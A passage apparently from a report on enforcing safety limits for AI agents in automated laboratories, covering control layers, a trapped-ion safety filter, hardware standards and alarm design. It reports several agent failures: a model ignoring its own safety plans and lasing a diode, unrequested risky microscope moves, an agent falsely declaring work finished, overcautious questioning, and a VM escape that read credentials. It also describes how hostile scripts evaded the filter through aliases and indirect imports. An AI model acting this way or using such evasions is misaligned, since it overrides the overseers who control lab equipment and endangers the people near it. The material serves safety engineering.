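4. Test: the software compares the simulated path with the limits.
5. Do: the equipment carries out the operation, and the software aborts it if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.

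A final step confirms that the equipment and materials ended up as intended.

In Safe-SDL's main example, an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The agent then revises the plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which keeps the reaction from producing heat faster than the cooling system can remove it. An allowed range for the total amount of catalyst would have permitted both plans.

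Safe-SDL's protocol includes a "rollback", but a laboratory cannot undo an experiment that is under way as a database restores its old records after an abort. Software cannot take half a dose of catalyst back out of a reactor, so a laboratory rollback can at best mean bringing the equipment to a safe state.

Safe-SDL does not yet report a test of the complete framework. It bases its argument on the designs of existing laboratory systems and published safety tests of language models, and leaves deployment results to future versions. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but doesn't identify the reaction or give reactor measurements. It also lists overheated reactions, robot collisions and mixed-up materials among past incidents, without saying where or when they happened.

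The framework also makes demanding assumptions. Sensors must measure every quantity that matters for safety, the controls must be strong enough to correct a problem, and the simulation must predict what the real equipment will do. These assumptions are reasonable for a robot arm or a well-studied heater, but much less so for a new reaction, which may release an unknown amount of heat. Safe-SDL recommends cautious assumptions about heat in such cases.

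Other projects have tested parts of the idea on real equipment. SafeLab's developers repeated 50 simulated robot movements on physical hardware and found that the simulation had correctly labelled 43 of them (86 percent) as safe or unsafe. That makes it useful for screening, but it was wrong about the other seven. VERID must simulate each block of commands before sending it to the robot. Its published case studies used only dye and water, so they show that it can catch problems with geometry and volume but provide no evidence about reactive chemicals.

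### Hazards that equipment limits cannot detect

A heater's temperature limit does not account for what is in the flask. Berkeley Lab's *Chemical Safety Alerts* include warnings about dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent that can decompose explosively in a runaway reaction. Similarly, a temperature limit on an incubator does not distinguish a harmless strain from a dangerous one, since both may be incubated at the same temperature.

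Laboratories therefore need a separate assessment of the materials and what they might do. In June 2026, researchers including several members of the Toronto team posted a paper on El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues say it could add the chemical assessment that their own checks lack, but they have not tested the two systems together.

Published scores are a reason for caution about relying on a language model for this assessment. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and none scored above 70 percent on identifying hazards. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the benchmark's leaderboard lists models from the same period, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores can't show how well a laboratory's current agent would do.

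Somewhat newer models also scored poorly on *LabOPBench* (2026), which included 21 tasks on experiment safety and reported two scores for each of eight models. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 50.8 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7's better score was 40.5 percent. With so few tasks, one answer changes a score by almost five points, and stronger models have come out since. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images and found that answering multiple-choice questions correctly did not ensure that a model's plans were safe. A laboratory that wants to use an agent as a safety reviewer should therefore give it complete plans to review, including some with known hazards, and count how many of those hazards it finds.

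The model also needs good information, and for new experiments there may be little. Ralph Stuart, a chemical hygiene officer, explains in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* (2023) that laboratory work is often novel and that the papers chemists use to develop procedures describe its risks poorly. The CAS Chemical Safety Library collects reports of hazardous reactions that laboratories have experienced and makes them public, so it is a good source for a list of forbidden combinations. But a combination that isn't in the library may be one that nobody has tried or reported.

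Biological procedures also leave many details unstated. Safe-SDL gives the example of "maintain sterile technique", which to a trained biologist covers cleaning surfaces, managing airflow and handling tools. For a robot, someone has to turn that instruction into separate rules, such as using a fresh tip for each culture and pausing work if an air monitor detects too many particles.

Screening is a further check on what people or agents ask a laboratory to make. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) reports that ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, has a safety tool that reviews requests so that the agent does not make dangerous chemicals. ChemCrow checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals, according to Safe-SDL. Nanowerk (2025) reports that SciGuard, a separate safeguard for chemistry models, also considers the user's apparent intent, safety guidelines and regulations before it allows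 an answer.

Lists of banned substances are quick to check but cover only known dangers, and judging intent from a short request is unreliable. Many campaigns can use a stricter method. If a campaign needs only a dozen reagents, the laboratory can allow those and refuse everything else. Safe-SDL points out that a list of allowed materials still works even if someone manipulates the language model into ignoring its training. The laboratory must still consider what the allowed materials could make together. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, lists human approval before high-risk actions as one possible safeguard.

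### Limits that protect the experiment

An agent that keeps everyone safe can still ruin the study by using up a unique sample, dropping the comparison group to make room for more promising recipes, or changing the analysis after seeing the results.

For a unique sample, the limit should apply to the sample itself and count every use. In Toronto, the campaign's injection limit did not count 11 injections that the agent had made before approval, or a solvent blank, which contained no sample. This caused no trouble because the wells held enough liquid. But if a tube had held only enough for 20 injections, the agent could have emptied it while the campaign record showed 11 still available. A better limit would reserve a fixed volume, perhaps enough for one complete repeat, and require a person's approval to use it.

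Comparison groups need protection from an agent searching for the best recipe. The four controls on the Toronto plate could never be the best recipe, so an agent free to redesign the plate might replace them with more recipes. The laboratory could require a minimum number of controls on every plate and fix their positions in advance. It should spread them across the plate, because wells at the edge lose more water than those in the middle.

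The agent also shouldn't be able to change the measure of success without permission. In Toronto, two of the oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than permanganate. An agent that ranked recipes by how much starting material reacted would have favoured the wrong ones. Before the results arrive, a planned analysis fixes the main measure, the rules for excluding data and the size of difference that counts. The agent can still explore other analyses, as long as it reports them separately.

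A plan should also state which conclusions the data can support. The Toronto team tested each recipe in a single well and estimated a measurement uncertainty of about 13 percent. The best results from three of the oxidants were too close together to rank, and the team didn't rank them. An agent could similarly report a tie whenever the difference between results is within the uncertainty.

Some limits should stop the agent until it has better evidence. Safe-SDL describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the target. Mass spectrometry could not distinguish the two, so the system went on to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. To fix this, the laboratory added nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure. A rule for later runs could require the results of both methods to agree before the agent uses the product in another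 reaction.

Small mechanical limits can protect results too. In one VERID experiment, an agent made a series of twofold dilutions with the pipette tips touching the bottom of each well. Dense dye collected there, and the tips carried too much of it into the next well, so most steps diluted the dye only about 1.4 to 1.5 times. The agent suspected poor mixing, but a person found the full cause by watching side-view video. With the tips at least 1.5 millimetres above the bottom and a better mixing method, each step diluted the dye by 1.92 to 1.99 times. The original height was mechanically safe, so the simulation would not have rejected it.

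### Who writes and revises the limits

No one person is likely to know enough to write all of these limits. Safe-SDL assigns the aims of the research to scientists, and the operating domain and barrier function settings to safety engineers and compliance officers. Equipment makers and integrators are responsible for the hardware's behavior. Scientists would still need to supply the limits that protect the experiment, because a safety engineer may not know which sample is irreplaceable.

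Visitors to a shared laboratory may need more help with safety. Hundreds of researchers come to the Molecular Foundry, a research centre at Berkeley Lab, each year. Many are students, and some want to try reactions with little precedent. The centre's permanent staff help them identify and reduce the hazards (Hatt, 2023). An autonomous laboratory that accepts experiments from remote users could offer the same help before turning a user's plan into limits on the agent.

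A safety margin should be based on the errors and faults that could occur. The 0.8 factor in the acetone example leaves only about 12 °C between the 75 °C limit and the temperature at which the pressure would reach 4 bar, roughly 87 °C. If the thermometer could be wrong by 2 °C, parts of the liquid could be 3 °C hotter than the sensor, and an unexpected 30 watts of heat could cause a 15 °C overshoot, the margin should be 20 °C and the limit 67 °C. Adding the worst cases is conservative, since they may not all happen at once, but it shows which uncertainty matters most. Here it is the overshoot, so measuring the heat of reaction would help far more than buying a better thermometer.

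That extra caution can slow experiments. If a reaction's speed doubles with every 10 °C, it would take about 1.7 times as long at 67 °C as at 75 °C. A limit can also exclude the discovery the campaign is looking for. Safe-SDL acknowledges that fixed limits confine a laboratory to conditions that people already understand, and suggests that future systems could widen their limits as they learn. It also proposes measuring how often the checks reject safe operations and how much of the intended range of experiments they allow.

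*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of laboratories that study materials such as gels and polymers, recommends treating failed runs as information about where the workable range ends. This is a good way to find out how thick a liquid a pipette can handle, because a failure wastes only one sample. It would be a dangerous way to find the pressure at which a vessel bursts. An agent could reasonably learn and adjust the pipetting limit itself, but a person should approve any change to the pressure limit.

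Safe-SDL would give a system more autonomy after a history without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. That isn't enough for a serious hazard, because a rare accident may not show up in that many runs. The runs also provide little evidence about conditions outside the limits in force at the time. To widen a limit on temperature or pressure, a laboratory needs measurements of the hazard itself, such as the heat released by a small sample of the mixture.

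Limits can become too loose as well as too tight. Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift and that reagents age and vary between batches, so a limit based on last year's calibration may no longer leave enough margin. Giving each limit an expiry date would force someone to review it, and a change of reagent or instrument should trigger an earlier review.

The campaign's results can show where a limit is too tight. If the best recipes keep appearing at the highest temperature the agent may use, better ones may exist just above it. The agent should report this and propose an experiment, but a person should decide whether to allow it. A chemist could then try the higher temperature with a few drops of material behind a shield before changing the limit for the whole campaign.

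## Enforcing limits between the agent and the instrument

An agent can read a limit, repeat it correctly and still send a command that breaks it, so a laboratory has to decide what software or hardware will block that command. The laboratory can apply a limit in seven main places, from the instructions the agent reads to a switch in the instrument's power circuit.

### One limit in seven places

The laboratory could apply the 75 °C limit on the closed vessel of acetone in several places. It could state the limit in the prompt, the agent's written instructions. It could build the limit into the agent's own software, so that the tool for setting the heater returns an error if the agent requests 76 °C. A separate program, which the agent cannot change, could check each command before it reaches the heater. A simulation of the whole operation, run beforehand, could show whether the temperature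 would exceed 75 °C at any point. The heater's driver or its internal firmware could reject the setting. A thermal cut-out could also open the power circuit when its own sensor gets too hot, without any software.

| Place | Information available | How it fails | If the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the agent has read, including the campaign's purpose | The agent forgets or misapplies the limit | Little protection |
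| Agent's software | The requested value | The agent uses another tool or changes the code | Works unless the agent can avoid it |
| Independent checker | The request, the approved limits and laboratory records | A limit is missing, or a command takes another route | Works for whatever the limits cover |
| Simulation | The predicted course of the whole operation | The real equipment behaves differently | Works if the prediction is right |
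| Device driver | The setting and the device's reported state | The device description is wrong, or other software bypasses the driver | Works for commands sent through the driver |
| Firmware | The device's own sensors | Its limits suit the device but not the sample | Works within those limits |
| Hard-wired interlock | Usually one switch or sensor | The part fails, or someone sets it wrongly or bypasses it | Works even if all the software is wrong |

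Protection is least certain when it depends on the component with the most information. An agent can learn from a label that a bottle contains acetone, but it may ignore that information. The cut-out responds only to temperature, so staff have to set it for the most volatile solvent that might be in the vessel, or reset it for each campaign. A limit that changes every week is easier to maintain in an independent checker, but a cut-out should also guard against temperatures that could burst the vessel.

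### Warnings, plans and a laser diode

An experimental physicist tested what happens when the prompt is the only safeguard. The physicist gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, control of a power supply connected to a small red laser diode, along with a meter that measured the light. Such a diode only glows until the current exceeds a threshold, above which it lases, producing a bright laser beam. Claude had to estimate the threshold without making the diode lase.

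The physicist counts 13 runs with eight versions of the prompt, but the published results list 14 runs. The diode lased in 11 of those 14 and stayed dim by accident in two others. The remaining run properly succeeded.

Claude usually raised the current in large steps to find the threshold roughly, then went back for a finer look. The large steps overshot the threshold, even when the prompt warned that the beam could injure the eyes of people in the room. Another prompt stated in capital letters that avoiding lasing was the top priority and that Claude could abandon the task. The diode stayed dim in that run, but only because Claude forgot to set the voltage. Claude then raised the current setting to 2.2 amps, nearly 200 times the threshold estimated in other runs. With the voltage set properly, the diode would have lased and probably burned out.

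In six runs, Claude was prompted to write a safety plan before it touched the equipment. The plans were sensible, but Claude did not follow its plan in any of the runs. One plan was to start the current at zero, take smaller steps as the light increased, and treat an output of a milliwatt or more as a sign of lasing. Claude then set the current to 50 milliamps and measured 10.3 milliwatts. In another run, it started at 20 milliamps, measured 6.14 milliwatts, and took that as the normal level of glow.

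The successful prompt included a typical threshold range of 5 to 20 milliamps, the right voltage, a cut-off of 0.5 milliwatts and a note that a low estimate was better than an accidental beam. Claude started at 1 milliamp, took smaller steps as the light output rose, and stopped at 11.8 milliamps with an output of 0.385 milliwatts. It reported 10 milliamps as a safe lower bound. Other runs had put the threshold at 11.5 to 12 milliamps, so even this run reached the threshold range.

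This experiment used only one model, one cheap type of diode and a single run for most of the prompts. The successful prompt also changed several things at once, so it's hard to say which helped. A numerical cut-off alone was not enough, because the diode lased three times in another run with the same 0.5-milliwatt figure. The experiment is good evidence that a limit in a prompt can fail, but not of how often that happens.

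The tool Claude used accepted any current from 0 to 5 amps. A much lower cap would have prevented lasing in every run, but choosing a useful cap requires some idea of the lasing threshold, which Claude was supposed to find. An easier way to protect the eyes of people in the room is to put the laser in a closed box with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the lid. This works whatever the threshold is.

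Newer models may do better, though nobody seems to have published a repeat of the diode test with one. The closest evidence is mixed. QuEra's agent made the opposite mistake, stopping to ask about actions with very little risk. In a 2026 experiment at Duke University, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 kept adjusting two settings long after this had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared the job finished. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the underlying physics questions separately, it answered them correctly. That resembles the diode runs, in which Claude wrote down the right warning signs and then failed to recognise them in its own measurements. But the Duke agent overlooked a better method rather than breaking a safety limit.

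### Agents that do more than they were asked

A task can also go wrong when the agent adds steps to it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. A careless movement can break the tip or scratch the sample. Each model attempted each of the 100 tasks three times.

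GPT-4o, the best of the four models, departed from its instructions in about 17 of 300 attempts (5.7 percent). In one case it was told only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. In another, it was told to capture an image and calculate friction, but it also took actions that nobody had requested. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". The final answer was sometimes correct anyway, so a laboratory that judged its agent only by results could miss the problem.

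All four models date from 2024, so the 5.7 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a current agent would do this. GPT-4o made ordinary errors far more often than unrequested movements, writing faulty code in 21.7 percent of attempts. A limit on tip movement would help with both kinds of mistake because it would apply regardless of why the agent sent the command.

Mandal and colleagues protected the most delicate operations, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, by withholding their documentation from the agent and instructing it to write code only from the documents it received. They considered having a person review risky actions but rejected this because waiting for people would slow the work.

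Withholding a manual makes a dangerous command less likely but does not block it. An agent might remember the command from its training or guess it from the names of similar ones. Removing the command from the interface would be safer, because the instrument would then reject it even if the agent wrote it correctly.

### Checking code before it reaches the hardware

The Duke team worked with physicists at the University of Maryland on a stricter barrier. Their laboratories study trapped ions, which are charged atoms or molecules that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. Wang and colleagues let the agent write its own scripts, but they control whether each script may run. A fixed menu of commands would be easy to police, but it would restrict the agent to experiments that someone had already programmed.

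The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter. The filter passes a request on only if it carries a token, a digital pass that matches the request's exact contents. A token from the automatic review works once, so the agent can't reuse it or attach it to a different command. A script gets one as follows:

1. The filter examines the structure of the code and rejects forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system.
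2. A simulator runs the script with software models in place of the devices. It records every operation the script would perform, including frequencies, voltages and pulses.
3. The filter compares each operation with the limits that staff have set for that particular device.
4. If everything is within the limits, the filter issues the token. If a value is too high or too low, it blocks the script. If the simulation can't reach a verdict, the filter blocks the script and refers it to a person.

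No language model takes part in this decision, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation from the agent has no effect on it.

Two pieces of equipment are too hazardous to leave to numerical limits. One is a valve that admits oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and the filter rejects any script that would operate it. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. The agent has no connection to the oven, which is stronger protection because it doesn't depend on anybody writing the right rule.

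The agent could still do useful work within the barrier. It built five stages of calibration, from laser cooling to measuring how long an ion keeps its quantum state, and needed advice on only one of them. It also used a separate waveform generator to cancel magnetic noise from the mains electricity, which extended the ion's signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds. The simulator did not cover the generator, so a person had to authorise its use. The agent also needed repeated advice to find a good correction.

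A simulation can miss what happens when a script reacts to its own measurements. The simulated light detector always reports a count of zero, so the simulator follows only the path for that result. If the real detector counts some light, the script might take an unchecked path. Testing every path soon becomes impractical, because a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has about a million (2²⁰) possible paths. The filter therefore tries to reject scripts whose hardware commands depend on a measurement taken during the run. This doesn't affect ordinary calibration scans, because their commands are fixed in advance.

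### An attack on the filter

Wang and colleagues then attacked their own filter on the Maryland system with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of the filter's internal parts. The scripts included 631 realistic calibrations, all of which the filter approved. This result is statistically compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to about half a percent for similar scripts. Staff are much less likely to switch off a safeguard that rarely blocks legitimate work.

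The filter also stopped every straightforward attempt to exceed a configured limit, including those that built up a value through repeated loops. But some hostile scripts got through by disguising forbidden operations as unfamiliar code, or by using functions that the simulator models imperfectly. A separate scanning tool could also run a file before the filter had reviewed it. QLab's plain-language *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes every unsafe or disallowed request as blocked, which is true only because it counts the successful evasions separately, as cases on the system's "boundary".

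Every successful evasion reached a device or the host computer indirectly, such as through an alias, a chain of helper functions or an unusual import, and none of the ordinary calibration scripts used indirect access. Wang and colleagues therefore plan to replace the list of forbidden constructs with a list of permitted ones. The filter would then reject any construct not on the list, and staff would have to extend the list when a legitimate script needed something new.

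Equipment missing from the configuration is a more immediate concern. Wang and colleagues write that the filter blocks commands to a device with no configured limits and refers the script to a person. Elsewhere they list such channels as outside the filter's scope and state that commands to them pass. The two statements may apply to different kinds of channel, but a laboratory that adopts the design should test this by removing a harmless device from the configuration and checking whether the filter blocks commands to it.

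The filter applies the limits to each script's commands separately. Suppose two laser channels feed one beam, and an earlier script left the first at its maximum. A later script could turn on the second channel, within that channel's limit, and make the beam too strong. Staff can write a limit on combined power, but to enforce it, the filter would also have to account for what the earlier script left running.

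### The Model Hardware Standard

While the Duke filter depends on a detailed simulator for one family of control software, the Model Hardware Standard is meant to put limits in the drivers of many kinds of equipment. Each driver accepts simple read and write commands and produces a description of its device, which includes the limits the driver will enforce and facts such as the weight of a robotic arm.

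An agent can control an instrument through the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect AI models to software), typed commands or code files. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for movements too fast for the agent to consider one at a time. Once such a file is running, the agent is no longer making the decisions, so limits in its prompt would have no effect. The driver's limits should still apply if the file sends its commands through the driver.

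The standard can also add limits on top of a manufacturer's own protection. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes a demonstration where an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 coordinated four robotic arms as they passed loads to one another. The standard's limits could stop the agent early, while the arms' existing safety system remained in control beneath them. This arrangement is sensible because a mistake in the new description can't weaken the existing protection.

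Outsiders can't yet examine how the standard enforces its limits. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that only a handful of companies had access to the preview. noze looked for the specification on 29 August 2026 and found no official public version. Anthropic has promised to release it as open source after the preview. Until then, there is no public licence, written security model or set of tests that a driver has to pass. Without such tests, two drivers could both be described as enforcing a temperature limit even if one blocks a command that exceeds it and the other only logs a warning.

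### Six induced faults

The most direct published test of the standard's protection comes from Carnegie Mellon. The team deliberately created six problems:

- a missing plate;
- a rotated plate;
- a plate reader that was already busy;
- a disconnected camera;
- a device that did not respond;
- an active emergency stop.

The system blocked the operation in all six cases before any device moved. The timing matters because a robotic arm that moves towards a rotated plate may drop it or hit something. The results show that the system had checks for these conditions and that they worked when the team tested them.

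The test establishes much less about reliability, because the team chose the six faults and may have known that the software checked for them. Even if the faults had been a random sample of everything that could go wrong, a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 40 percent.

All six problems were also present before the operation began. None involved a plate slipping halfway through a move, a sensor wrongly detecting a plate in place, or a valid command applied to the wrong sample. A plate of the right shape with the wrong contents would presumably pass. The test also did not cover a setting outside a device's permitted range, the most obvious thing for a driver to reject.

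A stronger test would repeat each fault perhaps 50 times, with different positions and timings, and add faults that begin during a movement. If 300 trials produced no failures, the failure rate for those kinds of faults would probably be below 1 percent. The team should also count how often the checks stop a normal run.

### SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS

Laboratories already had ways to connect instruments from different manufacturers. One of them, SiLA 2, dates from 2018 and was designed for laboratory automation. Each instrument offers a set of "features", which list the commands it accepts and the values it reports. A feature can also specify a parameter's unit and permitted range, so software can look up a shaker's maximum speed, for example.

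Factories use OPC UA to exchange data between machines and control systems. The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) applies it to laboratory instruments. LADS describes a device both as physical parts, which helps with maintenance, and as functions such as controlling a temperature or running a program. It also defines the states a device can be in, so other software can detect whether an instrument is running or has stopped.

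SiLA 2 better suits a laboratory that mainly wants to send commands to a mixed set of instruments. LADS better suits one that shares systems with a factory or needs a detailed record of each device's condition. For now, their main advantage over the Model Hardware Standard is that their specifications are public. According to noze, the new standard's distinctive feature is a description written for an AI model to read that includes physical constraints and safety limits.

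Connecting an instrument through any of the three does not by itself make it safe. A published maximum offers protection only if the instrument's software rejects higher values. The OPC UA family has a separate specification, OPC UA Safety, for messages between protective devices, because an ordinary data connection does not meet the requirements for them.

### Why protection is separate from control

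A control function keeps the equipment doing its job, such as holding a vessel at 70 °C. A protective function prevents harm if control fails, for example by cutting the heater's power at 80 °C. Safety engineers separate the two so that one fault can't both create the danger and disable the protection. IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants, requires enough separation that the control system can't compromise the protective one.

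The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, became a standard example of what can go wrong when software replaces hardware safeguards. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of its protection. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had one of the same software errors, but its separate hardware protection kept the error from hurting anyone.

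Separation also makes protection easier to test. Staff may change an agent's instructions or control code every day, and each change could introduce a new error. A thermal cut-out has one job, and may stay the same for years. But a cut-out can break without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until the vessel overheats. If it fails at an average rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, the chance that it will be broken when needed is roughly:

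P ≈ λT / 2

A cut-out that fails on average once in 50 years and is tested every year has about a 1 percent chance of being broken when needed. Monthly tests would reduce this to less than 0.1 percent.

Suppose that ten times a year the agent's commands would overheat the vessel, and only the cut-out stands in the way. With a 1 percent chance of failure, the vessel would overheat about once every ten years. A second cut-out that is equally good and completely independent would reduce this to once in a thousand years. In practice some failures affect both devices, perhaps because they share a sensor or because the same technician set both wrongly. If β is the share of failures that do so, the chance that both fail is approximately:

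P_both ≈ βP + [(1 − β)P]²

When β is 10 percent, the vessel would overheat about once every 93 years. That is much less often than with one cut-out, but almost eleven times as often as if the two devices failed independently. A second safeguard therefore helps much more if it has its own sensor and a different person checks its setting.

AI can create this kind of shared weakness. The University of Cambridge's *AI-Powered Code Compresses Microscope Software Development from Months to Weeks* (2026) describes a team that used ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to help write the control system for a specialised microscope. The researchers took good precautions by testing the code on a simulated instrument, having a second model check it, and requiring human review. But if a laboratory let one model write the driver, draft its limits and plan the experiments, the same misunderstanding about units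 could appear in all three, and the limit would then allow the mistaken command.

European law may soon affect how developers write these limits. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a Model Hardware Standard file that restricts an arm's speed and angles could count as a safety component. In that case, the maker's own declaration of conformity would not be enough for high-risk categories. The argument is strongest where people's safety depends on the file, and weaker for equipment like Universal Robots' arms, which have a separate safety system.

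### Wrong limits, bad sensors and ways around

A limit can be wrong even if every layer enforces it correctly. Suppose a researcher replaces the acetone with diethyl ether, which is more volatile, but leaves the temperature limit at 75 °C. At that temperature, the ether's vapour alone would reach about 3.5 bar, above the 3.2 bar that the laboratory meant to allow. Copying the limit into the checker, the driver and the firmware would not help, but a pressure relief valve would, because its setting is based on the strength of the vessel and doesn't depend on anyone knowing what is inside.

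A faulty sensor can mislead several layers at once. If the temperature probe slips out of the vessel, it will report something close to room temperature while the liquid gets hotter. The agent, the driver and the firmware may all rely on that probe and allow more heating. Software can sometimes detect this by comparing the reading with the expected temperature. In the earlier example, 100 watts should warm the vessel by about 6 °C in the first minute, so if the reading doesn't change, the software should switch off the heater. A cut-out with its own sensor fixed to the vessel would work even without that check.

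A command may also reach the instrument by a route that has no checks. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent could bypass the driver and move the robotic arm by saving a file in the arm's job folder, unless the computer restricts who can save files there. The agent might do this in good faith, to work around an error. The plate reader's on-screen buttons could be another route. TNW reports that Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, was able to escape the virtual machine meant to contain it and read login credentials on a Mac.

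The Duke team closes most such routes by giving the agent a connection that leads only to the filter, with no general access to the computer. A separate path for developers stayed open during the initial deployment. Laboratories often need a similar path for repairs, but the agent's account should not have permission to use it. Someone should also test each known route by sending a harmless command that the limits forbid, and repeat the test after every software update.

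Staff can weaken the limits too. A researcher might raise a maximum to finish one difficult run and forget to restore it, or tape down a lid switch during maintenance. At Toronto, a higher injection limit entered the campaign record without a new approval. Tightening a limit can also go wrong. The Duke filter stores its approvals to avoid simulating the same scripts again, and those approvals do not expire when staff tighten a limit. Unless an operator cancels them by hand, an old script could still run with a setting that the new limit forbids.

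To keep a script approved under old limits from running after the limits change, the filter could store the limits' version number with each approval and simulate the script again whenever that number changes. Wang and colleagues decided against repeating every simulation after each change because it would take too long during routine tuning. A faster method would be to keep the simulator's record of each script's operations and check it against the new limits. The script would need a new simulation only if it or the simulator had changed.

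## Alarms, human takeover and stopping a run safely

Few laboratories can keep a rested person in front of a display all night, so many rely on supervision by exception, in which software watches the run and calls a person only when something looks wrong. The A-Lab, for example, sends a Slack message to a sleeping student. The vigilance decrement no longer matters, because nobody is watching, but the software has to detect the fault, and often it can't. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* that robots in most of these laboratories handle objects without real-time error detection. A robot that drops a vial may therefore carry out the remaining steps with an empty gripper.

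### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a program checks camera images of a robot, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault. The program detects 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks:

- 100 coincide with a fault, and the program catches 95 of them;
- 99,900 do not, and the program raises a false alarm on 4,995 of them.

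Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2 percent. In general, if p is the fault rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

At one check a minute, an eight-hour night has 480 checks. The person on call would get about 24 false alarms a night and about one real alarm every two nights.

Better detection would hardly change this. Even if the program caught every fault, only 2 percent of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 49 percent, provided the program still caught 95 percent of faults. But if the cut came only from raising the alarm threshold, the program would catch about 58 percent of faults under the standard signal detection model.

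A second sensor of a different kind is a better solution. If a camera and a weight sensor each have the original error rates and their errors are independent, an alarm that requires both to detect a fault will catch 90 percent of faults, and 27 percent of its alarms will be real. Two images from the same camera would help much less, since the same reflection could cause a false alarm in both.

### Ignored alarms and the lessons of process plants

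People learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. In experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. A supervisor who did this with the program above would answer one alarm in 50 and miss nearly all the real faults.

Process plants have had problems with alarm overload for decades. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The accident influenced EEMUA 191, an alarm-management guide that a British association of equipment users first published in 1999. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. Both suggest that an operator can comfortably handle an average of about one alarm every ten minutes.

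The 24 false alarms a night, or one every 20 minutes, are well within that benchmark. But the benchmark assumes an operator who is awake at a console, and it limits the total number of alarms, not the share that are false. A laboratory that wakes people at home needs a far stricter target, perhaps one unnecessary call a month.

ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response. For each alarm, plant staff record the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the correct response and the time available. If nobody can name a response, the event should be logged instead. By this test, "plate finished" is not an alarm, and "incubator below 35 °C" is an alarm only if somebody can act on it.

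Plants also delay some alarms so that brief disturbances don't trigger them. A one-minute delay on an incubator's temperature alarm would prevent a call every time somebody opened the door. But the same delay on an alarm for a fast reaction could use up much of the time available to stop the reaction.

### What Chemist Eye's 88 and 95 percent measure

Chemist Eye, a safety monitor from the University of Liverpool, uses colour and depth cameras to locate people. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether they are wearing lab coats and whether anyone may have collapsed. Infrared cameras monitor fixed points, such as hotplates, for overheating. The system can play spoken warnings, message staff and move robots out of the way. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Chemist Eye*, tested it with recordings from a laboratory that has three mobile robots.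 In the abstract, they report scores of 88 percent for spotting hazards and 95 percent for making decisions.

The 88 percent figure refers to how often the models classified still images correctly. The largest test used 900 staged images of one to three people, some partly hidden. Overall scores ranged from 82.8 to 90.3 percent, depending on the model and on whether it was judging posture or lab coats, but none was 88 percent. The most likely source is one model's results for lab coats, which were 90.67 percent for people wearing one and 86 percent for people without. Those average 88.3 percent, although the paper gives the total as 86.07 percent. The team reported 97 percent in an earlier version of the paper (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), before adding these harder images.

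A single accuracy score also does not show how often a model raises false alarms. The better model for posture flagged 97 percent of images in which someone was down, but also 17 percent of those in which nobody was. If someone had collapsed in one check out of 1,000, only about one alarm in 176 would be genuine. YOLO, an older type of vision software, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent but missed 37 percent of the people who were down. The images were deliberately difficult, so an ordinary day should produce fewer errors, but real collapses are also much rarer than one in 1,000 checks.

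The 95 percent measures how often a model chose safe positions for the three robots after a simulated accident or fire, not how well it detected one. The positions had to keep the robots away from the hazard and from blocking one another. The best results were 19 successes in 20 trials, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 75 percent. Much of that success came from a fixed safety rule, which ordinary software applied to remove dangerous positions from the list before the model chose. Without this filter, the models mostly succeeded in between one and six trials out of ten, and sometimes moved robots close to the fire.

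Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested everything in simulation because a realistic test would have meant lighting fires near people and robots. They conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions alone but are promising as a source of alerts. The team used two small open models and GPT-4o mini, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model would probably score higher. But it could not make the robots drive faster, and a solvent fire can spread within seconds.

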